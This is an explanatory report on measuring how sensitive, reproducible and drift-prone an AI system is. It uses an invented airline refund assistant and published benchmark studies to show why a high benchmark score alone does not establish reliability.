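# Sensitivity, reproducibility and drift as measures of whether an AI system can be trusted

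## What do sensitivity, reproducibility and drift mean for an AI system?

An AI system's sensitivity is how much its behaviour changes when its input or internal numbers change slightly. Its reproducibility is whether it gives the same output again when nothing has changed. Drift is a change in its behaviour or performance over time. All three words have older and more exact meanings in metrology, the science of measurement, where they describe instruments such as scales and thermometers. Those meanings need some adjusting to fit a system that writes text and takes actions.

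### Language models, agents and benchmarks

A language model is a program that continues a piece of text. It works in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and it contains a very large set of numbers, the weights, whose values come from training. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token it knows, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability of coming next is

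pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is a setting called the temperature. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that marks the end.

Suppose a model is choosing among three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5, the first token's probability rises to 87%, and it approaches 100% as the temperature falls towards zero. The formula is undefined at zero, so the software takes the most probable token every time, which engineers call greedy decoding. At any higher temperature, the choice depends on a random draw. The draws come from an algorithm that turns a starting number, the random seed, into a sequence that looks random, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Because each token becomes part of the input for the next one, a single different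 draw early on can change the rest of the answer.

An agent is a language model that acts over many steps by calling tools, such as a browser or a database. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes agentic systems as ones that plan actions, use tools, check intermediate results and revise their plans. The example used from here on is an invented refund assistant for an airline. When a passenger writes to it, it looks up the booking and the fare rules, then either returns money to the passenger's card or issues a voucher. Under the airline's rule, anyone who cancels within 24 hours of booking gets the full fare back on the card, and anyone who cancels later gets a voucher. Our passenger cancels a €420 ticket after 20 hours, so the right result is €420 on the card. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that wrong charges or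 refunds were the most frequent failure across all the models tested on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks.

τ-bench is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, whose result people usually report as the share of tasks solved. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, call benchmarking the de facto method of evaluating AI and note that its results feed into design, procurement and oversight. A benchmark for the refund assistant might hold 200 passenger requests with the correct outcome for each, and a score of 90% would mean 180 correct outcomes.

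### The state of a system

To test whether an AI system does the same thing twice from the same state, a tester needs to know what that state includes. The state is everything that can affect the system's next output. It includes the weights, the prompt, settings such as temperature and maximum length, the random state, and the software and hardware that run the model. The prompt contains the passenger's message, the earlier turns of the conversation and, usually, standing instructions from the operator. The random state is the seed together with the random number generator's current place in its sequence. The software and hardware matter because small differences in arithmetic can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely.

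An agent also has memory and tools. Its memory holds what it has stored from earlier work, such as a note that this passenger complained in May. Its tools connect it to the booking database, the fare table and the calendar. If a clerk edits the fare table between two identical messages, the assistant starts from a different state each time, even though the words and weights are the same.

Hardly anyone can keep all of this constant. An airline that rents its model over the internet controls the prompt, the memory and most of the tools, and can choose some of the settings. The provider controls the weights, the software and the hardware, so when the airline's engineers say that nothing changed, they can speak only for the parts the airline controls.

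### The metrologists' definitions

The standard definitions are in the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (VIM). The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a committee of eight international organisations, published the third edition in 2008 and made minor corrections in 2012.

The basic notion is precision, which JCGM defines under *measurement precision* as the closeness of agreement between repeated measurements of the same or similar objects under specified conditions. Laboratories usually report it as a standard deviation or a similar measure. Precision differs from accuracy. For example, a scale that reads two kilograms too high every morning is precise but inaccurate. People confuse the two often enough that JCGM adds a note about it.

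Repeatability and reproducibility are both precision, measured under different conditions. Repeatability is precision when the procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location stay the same and the repeats are made over a short period (JCGM, *measurement repeatability* and *repeatability condition of measurement*). Reproducibility is precision under conditions that include different locations, operators and measuring systems (JCGM, *measurement reproducibility*). The chemists' union IUPAC gives "between-laboratory precision" as a synonym in its entry *measurement reproducibility*. The spread of readings shows repeatability when a chemist weighs one sample ten times on one balance in an afternoon, and reproducibility when ten laboratories each weigh that sample.

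When AI engineers ask whether a model's output is reproducible, they generally want to know whether the same model will give the same answer again to the same input. Metrologists call this repeatability. Other AI researchers use "reproducibility" more broadly. Schwartz and colleagues list leaked test data, undisclosed training data and unstable model versions among the field's reproducibility problems.

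Two terms avoid this confusion. *Same-state reproducibility* means identical output from identical weights, input, settings and random state. AI engineers call this reproducibility, but it is a very strict form of repeatability, because it either holds or fails and the random draws must match too. Engineers who want to guarantee it speak of deterministic inference. *Run-to-run consistency* means how similar the results are when one task is repeated and randomness is allowed. It is a matter of degree, so it is closer to ordinary laboratory repeatability. What metrologists call reproducibility also has an AI counterpart, in which two companies run the same published weights on different machines and compare the answers.

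JCGM's advice on defining repeatability and reproducibility applies unchanged to AI systems. A condition is a repeatability condition only with respect to a specified set of conditions, and a specification of reproducibility should state, as far as is practical, which conditions changed and which did not. "The assistant gave the same refund ten times out of ten" means little until the tester says whether the seed, the fare table and the conversation history were the same each time.

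### Sensitivity and its missing denominator

JCGM defines an instrument's sensitivity as the change in its reading divided by the change in the quantity being measured. A spring scale whose pointer moves three millimetres for each added kilogram has a sensitivity of 3 mm/kg. A scale's maker wants this number to be large enough for small differences in weight to show.

Tests of an AI system usually focus on changes that should make no difference. A tester makes a *perturbation*, a deliberate small change such as paraphrasing the request or rounding the weights, and checks how much the behaviour changes. A paraphrase is more like the temperature of the room around the scale than the load on the pan, so ideally the behaviour would not change at all. This applies only to changes that leave the task the same. If the passenger cancels after 30 hours instead of 20, the refund should become a voucher,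 and an assistant that pays out in both cases has failed to respond to a relevant change.

In medicine, sensitivity also means the share of sick people whom a test correctly identifies. IUPAC warns against confusing the two meanings in its entry *sensitivity of a measuring system*. Papers on AI classifiers often use the medical meaning, which is not meant here.

The quotient cannot be calculated for text, because a paraphrase has no size in any agreed unit and "refund" and "voucher" are not numbers. The full text of the VIM published by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) excludes nominal properties from measurement. These have no magnitude, such as the colour of a paint sample or the sequence of amino acids in a protein chain. A model's answer is much like the amino acid sequence, because it is also a string whose order matters.

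Counting, however, is allowed. A tester can run n requests under two conditions, A and B, and count how many results differ:

flip rate = (number of requests whose result under A differs from the result under B) / n

The *flip rate* counts changes in either direction. Suppose rewording all 200 requests in the airline's benchmark turns 10 correct refunds into wrong ones and 10 wrong ones into correct ones. The score stays at 90%, but the flip rate is 10% (20 out of 200).

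JCGM adds that the change in the measured quantity must be large compared with the instrument's resolution. The nearest equivalent for a language model is the *noise floor*, the variation that appears when nobody has deliberately changed anything. If 10% of results differ between two runs with the same wording, a 10% flip rate after rewording is no evidence that the rewording had any effect.

Metrologists now treat nominal properties more fully. ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), the draft of a fourth edition, gives nominal properties their own chapter, with terms for "examining" one, the counterpart of measuring a quantity. The vote on the draft ran from April to July 2026. The minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) record a workshop on AI the previous November. One of its main conclusions was that metrologists and AI researchers need a shared terminology.

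### Drift, narrow and wide

The JCGM entry *instrumental drift* defines drift as a "continuous or incremental change over time in indication" caused by changes in the instrument. A note adds that drift does not include the effects of changes in the quantity being measured or in any recognised outside influence. For example, a thermometer is not drifting if it reads higher in July than in January because July is warmer.

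The usage in AI is looser, and this report follows it for practical reasons. *Drift* will mean a change in behaviour or performance over time, whether the model, its inputs, its surroundings or its accumulated context caused it. Someone who uses a model through a provider often cannot tell which of these is responsible, at least at first, and the passenger who receives a voucher loses the same amount whatever the cause.

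JCGM's entry *stability of a measuring instrument* gives two ways to quantify stability, the opposite of drift. One is the time a property takes to change by a stated amount, and the other is the amount it changes in a stated time. For the refund assistant, the airline could record how many weeks pass before 2% of a fixed set of requests get a different outcome, or what share get a different outcome after 30 days.

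### One assistant, four ways to go wrong

Each property can fail while the others hold. The table shows four versions of the assistant handling the same €420 ticket. Wording A is "Please cancel my flight and refund me," and wording B is "I can't travel any more, can I have my money back?" The tester restores the same state before every repeat, including the seed and the database.

| Version | Wording A, repeated today | Wording B, repeated today | Both wordings, a month later |
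|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | always €420 | always a voucher | same as today |
| Not reproducible | €420 about half the time | €420 about half the time | same as today |
| Drifting | always €420 | always €420 | always a voucher |
| Steady and wrong | always a voucher | always a voucher | same as today |

A tester who tries only wording A will find no problem with the sensitive version. In the non-reproducible version, the wording has no effect beyond the noise floor, and the results vary because some part of the state is changing without the tester's knowledge. If the tester had let the seed vary, the same pattern would show poor run-to-run consistency but would not be evidence about same-state reproducibility. Fixing the seed would then make the result repeat, although whether a given passenger got the money would still have depended on chance.

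The drifting version might have received new weights from its provider during the month. But performance can also drift while the assistant's behaviour stays the same. Suppose the airline shortens its window from 24 hours to 12 and nobody updates the assistant's instructions. The assistant still pays €420 after 20 hours, which is now wrong and loses the airline money. This is drift under the wider definition but not under JCGM's, because the instrument hasn't changed.

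The last version is like a scale that reads two kilograms too high. You can find its error only by comparing its results with the fare rules, because the results agree perfectly when you repeat or reword the request.

### Trustworthiness and reliability

Here, an AI system is trustworthy for a stated use when the people who depend on it have good enough evidence to justify relying on it for that use. Trust, by contrast, is an attitude that people can hold without any evidence.

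How reliable an AI system needs to be depends heavily on its stated use. Adel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, argue that both trustworthiness and its evaluation should fit the system's purpose and setting. A clinic may need greater accuracy than a less sensitive setting. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed eighteen senior practitioners, including an architect of driver-assistance systems who aims for a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one failure in a hundred million hours. An airline's refund assistant doesn't need to be that reliable. The airline might accept one that is right nine times in ten if a clerk checks each payment, but not allow it to issue refunds alone. The Princeton University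 researchers also distinguish between systems that help a person and systems that replace one, and they set a much higher standard for those that replace one.

Reliability is a narrower notion. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, uses the definition from an international specification, ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022. An item is reliable if it can "perform as required, without failure" over a set time interval and in set conditions. For the airline, "as required" means the refund that the fare rules prescribe. "Without failure" means that one successful run is not enough. The time interval makes drift relevant, and the conditions should include the ordinary variety in how passengers write.

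The Princeton University group divides reliability into consistency across runs, robustness to altered conditions, predictability and safety. Consistency overlaps heavily with reproducibility, and robustness with sensitivity, while drift has no category of its own. Predictability concerns whether an agent's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds, and safety concerns how much damage its failures do. Sensitivity, reproducibility and drift cover neither, so an assistant that does well on all three could still, in a rare failure, send a passenger €42,000.

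## Why is a high benchmark score not enough to trust a system?

A benchmark score is an average over tasks, and testers usually hold everything else constant while they collect it. Suppose the airline's refund assistant scores 90% on its 200 requests. The testers wrote each request in one wording, ran it once and did all of this on one day. If y(i, w, r, d) is the result for request i in wording w on run r and day d, with 1 for a correct refund and 0 for a wrong one, then

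score = (1/200) Σᵢ y(i, w₀, r₀, d₀) = 0.90

where w₀, r₀ and d₀ are the one wording, run and day that the testers used.

The score doesn't show which 20 requests failed, but the testers can easily fix that by publishing the result of every request. They can't fix the other gaps this way, because they tested each request in only one wording, once, on one day, and so have no data on other wordings, runs or days. Adding 2,000 more requests tested the same way would make the average more precise but wouldn't supply that data. Two assistants can therefore both score 90% even if one of them gives different answers when passengers word their requests differently, on a second attempt, or a month later.

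Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much an agent's benchmark score varies between runs. They collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from real software projects, using three models and two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step). They note that most papers report a score from one run per task. In their data, an agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at a temperature of zero. A reported improvement of two or three points could therefore be noise.

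*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) uses an existing method to calculate that detecting a real improvement takes about 9 runs for a gain of two points and about 36 for a gain of one. Halving the gain quadruples the runs needed because the random error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs.

### Two systems that score 80%

Averaging over more runs gives a steadier score, but the score doesn't show the individual results that produced it. For example, two systems, A and B, might each attempt ten tasks five times and succeed in 40 of the 50 attempts.

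| System | Tasks 1 to 8 | Tasks 9 and 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 on each | 0 of 5 on each | 40 of 50 |
| B | 4 of 5 on each | 4 of 5 on each | 40 of 50 |

Suppose the tasks are kinds of refund request, and tasks 9 and 10 are group bookings and tickets bought with air miles. The airline can send those two kinds to its clerks, who then do a fifth of the work, and leave the other eight to A, which gets them right. B gets one in five requests of every kind wrong, and nothing about a request shows whether B will get it wrong, so the clerks would have to check all ten kinds to catch its errors.

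A tester who runs each task only once might not notice that A and B have the same average score. A scores 8 out of 10 every time. If B has an 80% chance of passing each task, it scores 9 or 10 in about 38% of runs, exactly 8 in 30%, and 7 or fewer in 32%, so the tester is roughly equally likely to rank B above, level with or below A.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw the same contrast in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, the study behind the Princeton comment to NIST. They argue that a fixed set of failures permits targeted debugging and safe use with guardrails, while unpredictable failures do not. This slightly understates how useful B can be. If the airline has B work out each refund five times before paying, then uses the majority answer, the share of correct refunds rises from 80% to about 94%. Voting doesn't help A, whose wrong answers are the same every time.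 But voting helps B this much only if its failures are independent of each other, and it works only for actions that can wait for the vote. The airline must also know that its system fails the way B does.

A real agent can have a stable overall score while its results on individual tasks vary from run to run. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran one mid-range model, GLM-5.1, five times in the same configuration. Its overall quality index averaged 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.94. Yet of the 32 test cases, 15 passed formal verification every time, one failed every time, and 16, half the total, passed in some runs and failed in others. *AgentLens* used a model that was expected to be unstable, so a stronger one might well show fewer such cases.

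*SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, contains a starker example. On one expense-reimbursement task, Anthropic's Opus and Alibaba's Qwen each had a best score of 0.80 in three runs, but Qwen scored only 0.10 on another run. ByteDance's Doubao scored 0.10 all three times, which looks like A's kind of failure. Three runs of one task are weak evidence about any of these models, but they show how a tester who reports only one run can hide a model's inconsistency, even by accident.

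### Accuracy on the benchmark and beyond it

The weakness in the plan for A is that passengers will bring tasks other than these ten. The airline knows which two of the ten A fails, but it doesn't know how A will do on the others.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report, give names to the two quantities involved. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the fixed set of items in the benchmark. *Generalised accuracy* is performance on all potential items similar to those. If pᵢ is a system's chance of solving task i, then

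benchmark accuracy = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

generalised accuracy = the mean of p over all tasks of that kind

The estimate of both may be the same number, as it is for A and B, while the uncertainty around it differs. Let W be the variance within tasks, which is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and let V be the variance between tasks, which is the variance of the pᵢ themselves. With n tasks and K runs of each, textbook sampling theory gives

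standard error of benchmark accuracy = √(W / nK)

standard error of generalised accuracy = √(V / n + W / nK)

A's results never vary within a task, so W is 0 and V is 0.16. For B, W is 0.16 and V is 0. If we take the pattern in the table at face value, A's 80% has no error as a measure of performance on the ten tasks, but a standard error of 12.6 percentage points as an estimate of performance on tasks in general. B's standard error is 5.7 points in both cases, so A's score is more precise than B's for the benchmark but less precise for tasks in general. Running every task a thousand times would bring B's error below half a point, but A's error for tasks in general would stay at 12.6 points because only new tasks can reduce it.

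The NIST researchers tested 22 models on three benchmarks. They then fitted a generalised linear mixed model, which uses all the results to estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, some pairs of AI models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. For such a pair, a buyer has evidence that the higher scorer is better at the benchmark questions, but no good evidence that it is better at similar ones.

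The method also separates V from W in real data. The AI models averaged roughly 83% on each of two task sets from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark: "Penguins in a Table", which contains word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", which contains logical arguments to judge valid or invalid. Results on any one question were more consistent in the penguin set, but the penguin questions differed more from each other. The penguin set is therefore closer to A's pattern and the logic set to B's.

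NIST also found that on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for AI models. Different questions may be hard for people and for models, or the writers' ratings may be wrong. Either way, the airline should not assume that its clerks can guess which unfamiliar requests A will fail. It would have to test more kinds of request to find out.

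### Whether the items represent anything

Generalised accuracy covers tasks similar to the benchmark's items, and its calculation treats those items as a random sample, which they often are not. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. In 12.3% of the benchmarks, all the items came from data that was easy to get, and in another 27.0% some did. Only 17.1% used any random sampling. The reviewers give the example of a benchmark built from a mathematics exam that candidates sit without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so the results would not predict how a model performs on larger numbers.

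The review mainly examines construct validity, which is whether a test measures what people claim it measures. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by Keller, Steed and Bergman, gives the example of claims about "mathematical reasoning" that rest on accuracy at answering maths problems. Bean's team found that 78.2% of the benchmark papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. About half the papers (53.4%) offered evidence of construct validity. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so most gave readers no way to tell a real difference from noise.

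These figures are somewhat uncertain. Agreement between two experts reviewing the same paper was moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect), and the papers date from 2018 to 2024, so newer benchmarks may be better. The difficulty remains, though. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026), a method for auditing benchmarks question by question, starts with an example from BBQ, a test of social stereotyping, in which a grandson and grandfather try to book an Uber. A model could get the question wrong through prejudice about age or because it lost track of who was who, and the score would be the same.

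### Errors in the marking

Even a well-chosen task produces a misleading score if the marking is wrong. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark used in the study of 60,000 attempts. Each problem gives the model a description of a software fault to repair, and hidden tests determine whether the repair works. OpenAI created this version in 2024, after software engineers had checked 1,699 problems, with three engineers per problem, and kept 500.

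OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second check. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems (27.6% of the set) that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. The auditors found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. Of the 138, 35.5% had tests that required details a correct repair did not need. For example, one test imports a function named get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the task, so a working repair that uses any other name fails. Another 18.8% had tests that checked for features that were not in the task, and 5.1% had other defects.

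The auditors looked only at problems that a model had trouble with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. If no legitimate repair could pass any of those, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the best published score at the time was already 80.9%.

The audit also found that models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems and solutions, which are public. Given a short hint about one task, GPT-5.2 produced the exact original repair. Gemini 3 Flash could recite details of another task from just its identification number. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible, in at least one case by recalling the software's release notes. Memorized answers raise the score while bad tests lower it, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount can't correct the total.

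OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best models went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later the same year, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents working with a human researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate group of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it withdrew its recommendation. If 30% are broken, at least ten points of an 80.3% score must come from broken tasks. Tests that check too little can explain some of these passes, because they accept incomplete repairs.

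OpenAI has an interest in how people judge coding models because it sells them, but it contradicted its own advice in the second audit, which makes the finding easier to believe. The problem also occurs outside programming. Rabanser's group used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

Repeated runs do not expose errors like these. A mistake in the answer key can cause the same failure in every run, which then looks like a fixed weakness of the system, as in A.

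### The reply that capability brings reliability

Someone who trusts scores can accept all of this and still reasonably argue that better benchmarks will fix the marking and that the variation will disappear by itself as systems improve. A system that succeeds at everything would do so on every run and with every wording, and it would be right to state full confidence. On this view, separate measures of reliability describe a temporary weakness, and developers would do better to work on capability.

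Rabanser and colleagues accept the reply's logic at 100% accuracy but call it "practically vacuous" below that. The reply has more force than this suggests, because accuracy limits how often results can differ between runs. Suppose a system has an average success rate of p, and we run every task twice in identical conditions. If every task has the same chance of success, as with B, one run succeeds and the other fails with probability 2p(1 − p). If each task always succeeds or always fails, as with A, no results differ. For any other system with the same accuracy, the share of results expected to differ is between 0 and 2p(1 − p).

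| Accuracy | Flip rate between two identical runs | Failures in 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% to 32% | 20,000 |
| 90% | 0% to 18% | 10,000 |
| 99% | 0% to 2% | 1,000 |
| 99.9% | 0% to 0.2% | 100 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 |

High accuracy limits how much a system's results can vary. At 80% accuracy, up to about 40% of results could change from one run to the next, but at 99% no more than about 2% could. Even a 99% score doesn't show whether the remaining failures fall on a recognisable 1% of requests or could affect any passenger. For an airline with 100,000 requests a year, that determines whether clerks can handle 1,000 known cases or must search all the requests for 1,000 errors.

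The reply also depends on what "100%" means. A system that succeeds at every task, in every wording, on every run and every date, is reliable by definition, but a tester can establish that only by varying the wording, the run and the date. A score of 100% on a benchmark doesn't show that the system is reliable, because the benchmark tests one wording of each task on one date.

Rabanser's group adds that systems will keep scoring below 100%, because researchers build harder benchmarks as systems improve. This argument fits research better than it fits the airline, whose fare rules don't get harder as models improve. Capability is most likely to catch up on a fixed, narrow job. So far there is little evidence of a general catch-up. Across the 15 models the group tested, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, overall reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose.

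### Benchmarks near the ceiling

The reply should be most convincing for benchmarks that the strongest models have nearly saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models score close to its practical ceiling and testers can no longer tell them apart statistically.

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce published research from its code and data. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) ran five OpenAI agents, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, five more times each and asked them after every task how confident they were. None of the agents appeared to do better than random guessing at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones. The agents scored near the maximum, so there were few failures to judge by and the result is less firm than it sounds. Still, it counts against the idea that an accurate agent will also know when to ask a person for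 help.

Testers can also still find differences in failure rates. A system that is right 99.9% of the time makes 1,000 errors in a million requests, and one that is right 99.999% of the time makes 10, although both would probably get full marks on a test of 200 items. Measuring such rates by brute force is expensive. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) works through the case of a failure rate p of 10⁻⁵ and a desired standard error ε of 10⁻⁶:

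n ≈ p / ε² = 10⁻⁵ / (10⁻⁶)² = 10⁷

That is ten million attempts. The researchers found a way that needed fewer attempts, because failures followed systematic patterns instead of falling evenly across inputs. For models with error rates between 0.01% and 0.1%, their estimates had a standard error of about 1% of the error rate. The patterns are also mildly encouraging for the airline, since failures with a pattern are more like A's than B's.

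Errors in a benchmark's answer key matter most when scores are high. If 2% of the answers in the key are wrong, a system that gets everything right scores 98%, and so might one with real faults. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) removed wrong labels and ambiguous questions from examples in fifteen popular benchmarks. The leading models of the time still failed some simple items, including primary-school word problems. Newer models may pass these items, but the results still show that people had been treating some real failures as label noise.

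Instead of averaging over errors, *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) proposes measuring the zero-error horizon, the largest problem size up to which a system makes no mistakes. If a model multiplies every pair of numbers up to 100 correctly and a slightly altered version gets one product wrong at size 10, the horizon falls from 100 to 9, while accuracy falls by a hundredth of a percentage point. The horizon is therefore useful for detecting errors but unstable as a measurement, because one chance error can move it a long way.

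Even a perfect test result would be only modest evidence that the refund assistant is reliable. An assistant that gets 1.5% of refunds wrong still has about a 5% chance of getting 200 out of 200 right, so a single perfect run rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above roughly 1.5%. At 100,000 requests a year, a 1.5% failure rate would mean 1,500 wrong refunds. The calculation also assumes that passengers write the way the testers did, so a perfect score would not rule out the wording-sensitive assistant described earlier.

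## How much do answers change when only the wording changes?

A tester can find failures that a benchmark's single wording misses by rewording each task without changing its meaning and counting how many results change.

### How to measure it

The tester first chooses what kind of change to make. The mildest is to change the format, such as by writing "ANSWER:" instead of "Answer:" or numbering the options of a multiple-choice question instead of lettering them. The tester can also paraphrase the question, add typos, reorder the options, or put new names and numbers into the same problem. Changing the numbers, unlike changing the names, usually changes the correct answer, so each version with new numbers needs its own answer key.

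The next step is to check that each paraphrase keeps the original meaning. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) applied three filters to paraphrases written by a language model. They discarded any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, had a language model judge whether both versions asked for the same information, and had a separate program check that each version implied the other. People who checked about 1,250 of the remaining pairs judged the two questions equivalent in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark. A few per cent of the paraphrases may therefore have been different questions, which even a perfect system might answer differently.

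A change of emphasis is harder to classify than a plain paraphrase. *Framing Matters* (2026) reports that retelling decision problems in value-laden language changed models' answers about 21 percentage points more often than paraphrasing them did. More vivid storytelling changed answers no more often than paraphrasing. A tester who counts value-laden retellings as paraphrases will therefore overestimate how sensitive a model is to wording.

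The tester then runs every version of every item, with the other conditions held as constant as possible, and reports the results in more than one way. Let y(i, w) be 1 if the system gets item i right in wording w and 0 if it doesn't, with n items in all. Then

accuracy in wording w: A(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ y(i, w)

spread = highest A(w) − lowest A(w)

worst-case accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ (lowest y(i, w) over all wordings w)

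The spread shows how much the score depends on wording. Worst-case accuracy is the share of items that the system gets right in every wording. The flip rate compares two wordings item by item.

Suppose the refund assistant handles 200 requests in three wordings and fails 20 requests in each, but never the same request twice. It scores 90% in all three wordings, so the spread is zero. Its worst-case accuracy is 70%, because 60 requests fail in at least one wording, and the flip rate between any two wordings is 20%.

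The gap between the best and worst scores and the worst-case accuracy both depend on how many wordings are tested, so neither means much unless the tester also reports that number. If the wording had no effect on average and every result were an independent draw with a 90% chance of success, the best and worst scores on 200 requests would still differ by about 5 points across five wordings, 6.5 points across ten and 11 points across a hundred. Worst-case accuracy can fall as the tester adds wordings, but it can't rise.

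### The prompt-robustness ratio

Rabanser and colleagues condense the comparison into one number. They had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task and calculated

prompt robustness = min(accuracy on paraphrases / original accuracy, 1)

An assistant whose accuracy falls from 90% to 81% on the paraphrases has a ratio of 0.9. Dividing makes systems with different accuracies comparable, and capping the ratio at 1 prevents a system from scoring higher because it happened to do better on the paraphrases.

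The ratio uses only averages, so it can miss changes in individual decisions. For example, an assistant might receive 100 cancellation requests, of which 50 qualify for a refund and 50 for a voucher. It gives a refund if the message contains the word "refund" and a voucher otherwise. If every passenger writes "please refund me", it refunds everyone and gets 50 right. If every passenger writes "can I have my money back?", it gives everyone a voucher and gets the other 50 right. The ratio is 50/50, a perfect 1, even though every decision has changed and the flip rate is 100%.

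Let a be the share of items whose answers change from right to wrong after rewording, and b the share whose answers change from wrong to right.

accuracy on paraphrases = original accuracy − a + b

flip rate = a + b

The ratio depends on the difference between a and b, so equal losses and gains cancel. The flip rate depends on their sum.

Rewording questions can change a model's results on many individual questions while barely changing its average accuracy. Faghih's group tested 13 models, the strongest of which was GPT-4.1, on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. Average accuracy usually changed by less than five percentage points. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 got 38.3% right with the original wording and 38.4% when the researchers used its most common result for each question across all wordings. But these two results differed on 13.9%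 of the questions. For Qwen-3 1.7B, a small model, accuracy on the TruthfulQA benchmark stayed the same even though 23.1% of the results changed.

Faghih's group sorted answers to factual questions into correct, incorrect and "not attempted", so some of those changes are between a wrong answer and no answer, rather than gains and losses that cancel out. These changes don't affect accuracy, but a passenger would rather hear "I don't know" than a false statement about the fare rules.

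Testers also differ in what they count as a flip. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) counts every changed answer, including a change from one wrong answer to another. Under one type of perturbation, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano both had flip rates of about 19.5%, but Qwen's accuracy fell by 6 points and GPT-4.1-Nano's fell by 8. Testers who report a flip rate should therefore state whether it counts changed answers or changed correctness, and should also report the change in accuracy.

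### Prompt formats and altered arithmetic problems

Two early studies did much to establish that wording matters. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested changes smaller than a paraphrase. They wrote a grammar that generates prompt formats differing only in separators, spacing, capitalization and numbering style. They then tested several models of the time on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using ten randomly drawn formats for each task.

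The median spread in accuracy across prompt formats was 7.5 percentage points. On a fifth of the tasks, the spread was at least 15 points in every configuration of Meta's LLaMA-2, and the largest, with the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, was 76 points. Larger models and extra worked examples in the prompt did not remove the effect. The formats that suited one model often didn't suit another, so researchers could not have solved the problem by agreeing on a good format. When one size of LLaMA-2 beat another by at least two points in one format, there was about a 14% chance that a different format would reverse the result by at least as much.

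In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) altered the problems themselves. They took 100 arithmetic word problems from GSM8K, a popular school-level benchmark, and turned each into a template with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times, producing 50 sets of 100 problems that required the same reasoning as the originals. They tested 25 models on these sets.

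Scores varied from set to set, with a gap between the best and worst sets of over 12 points for Gemma2-9B and around 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Changing the names affected scores less than changing the numbers did. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was above the centre of the range for the altered ones. The researchers suggested that some of the original problems had leaked into the training data.

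Adding a clause that should not change the answer had the largest effect, lowering accuracy by up to 65 points. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Mirzadeh's group proposed that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data and could not reason logically.

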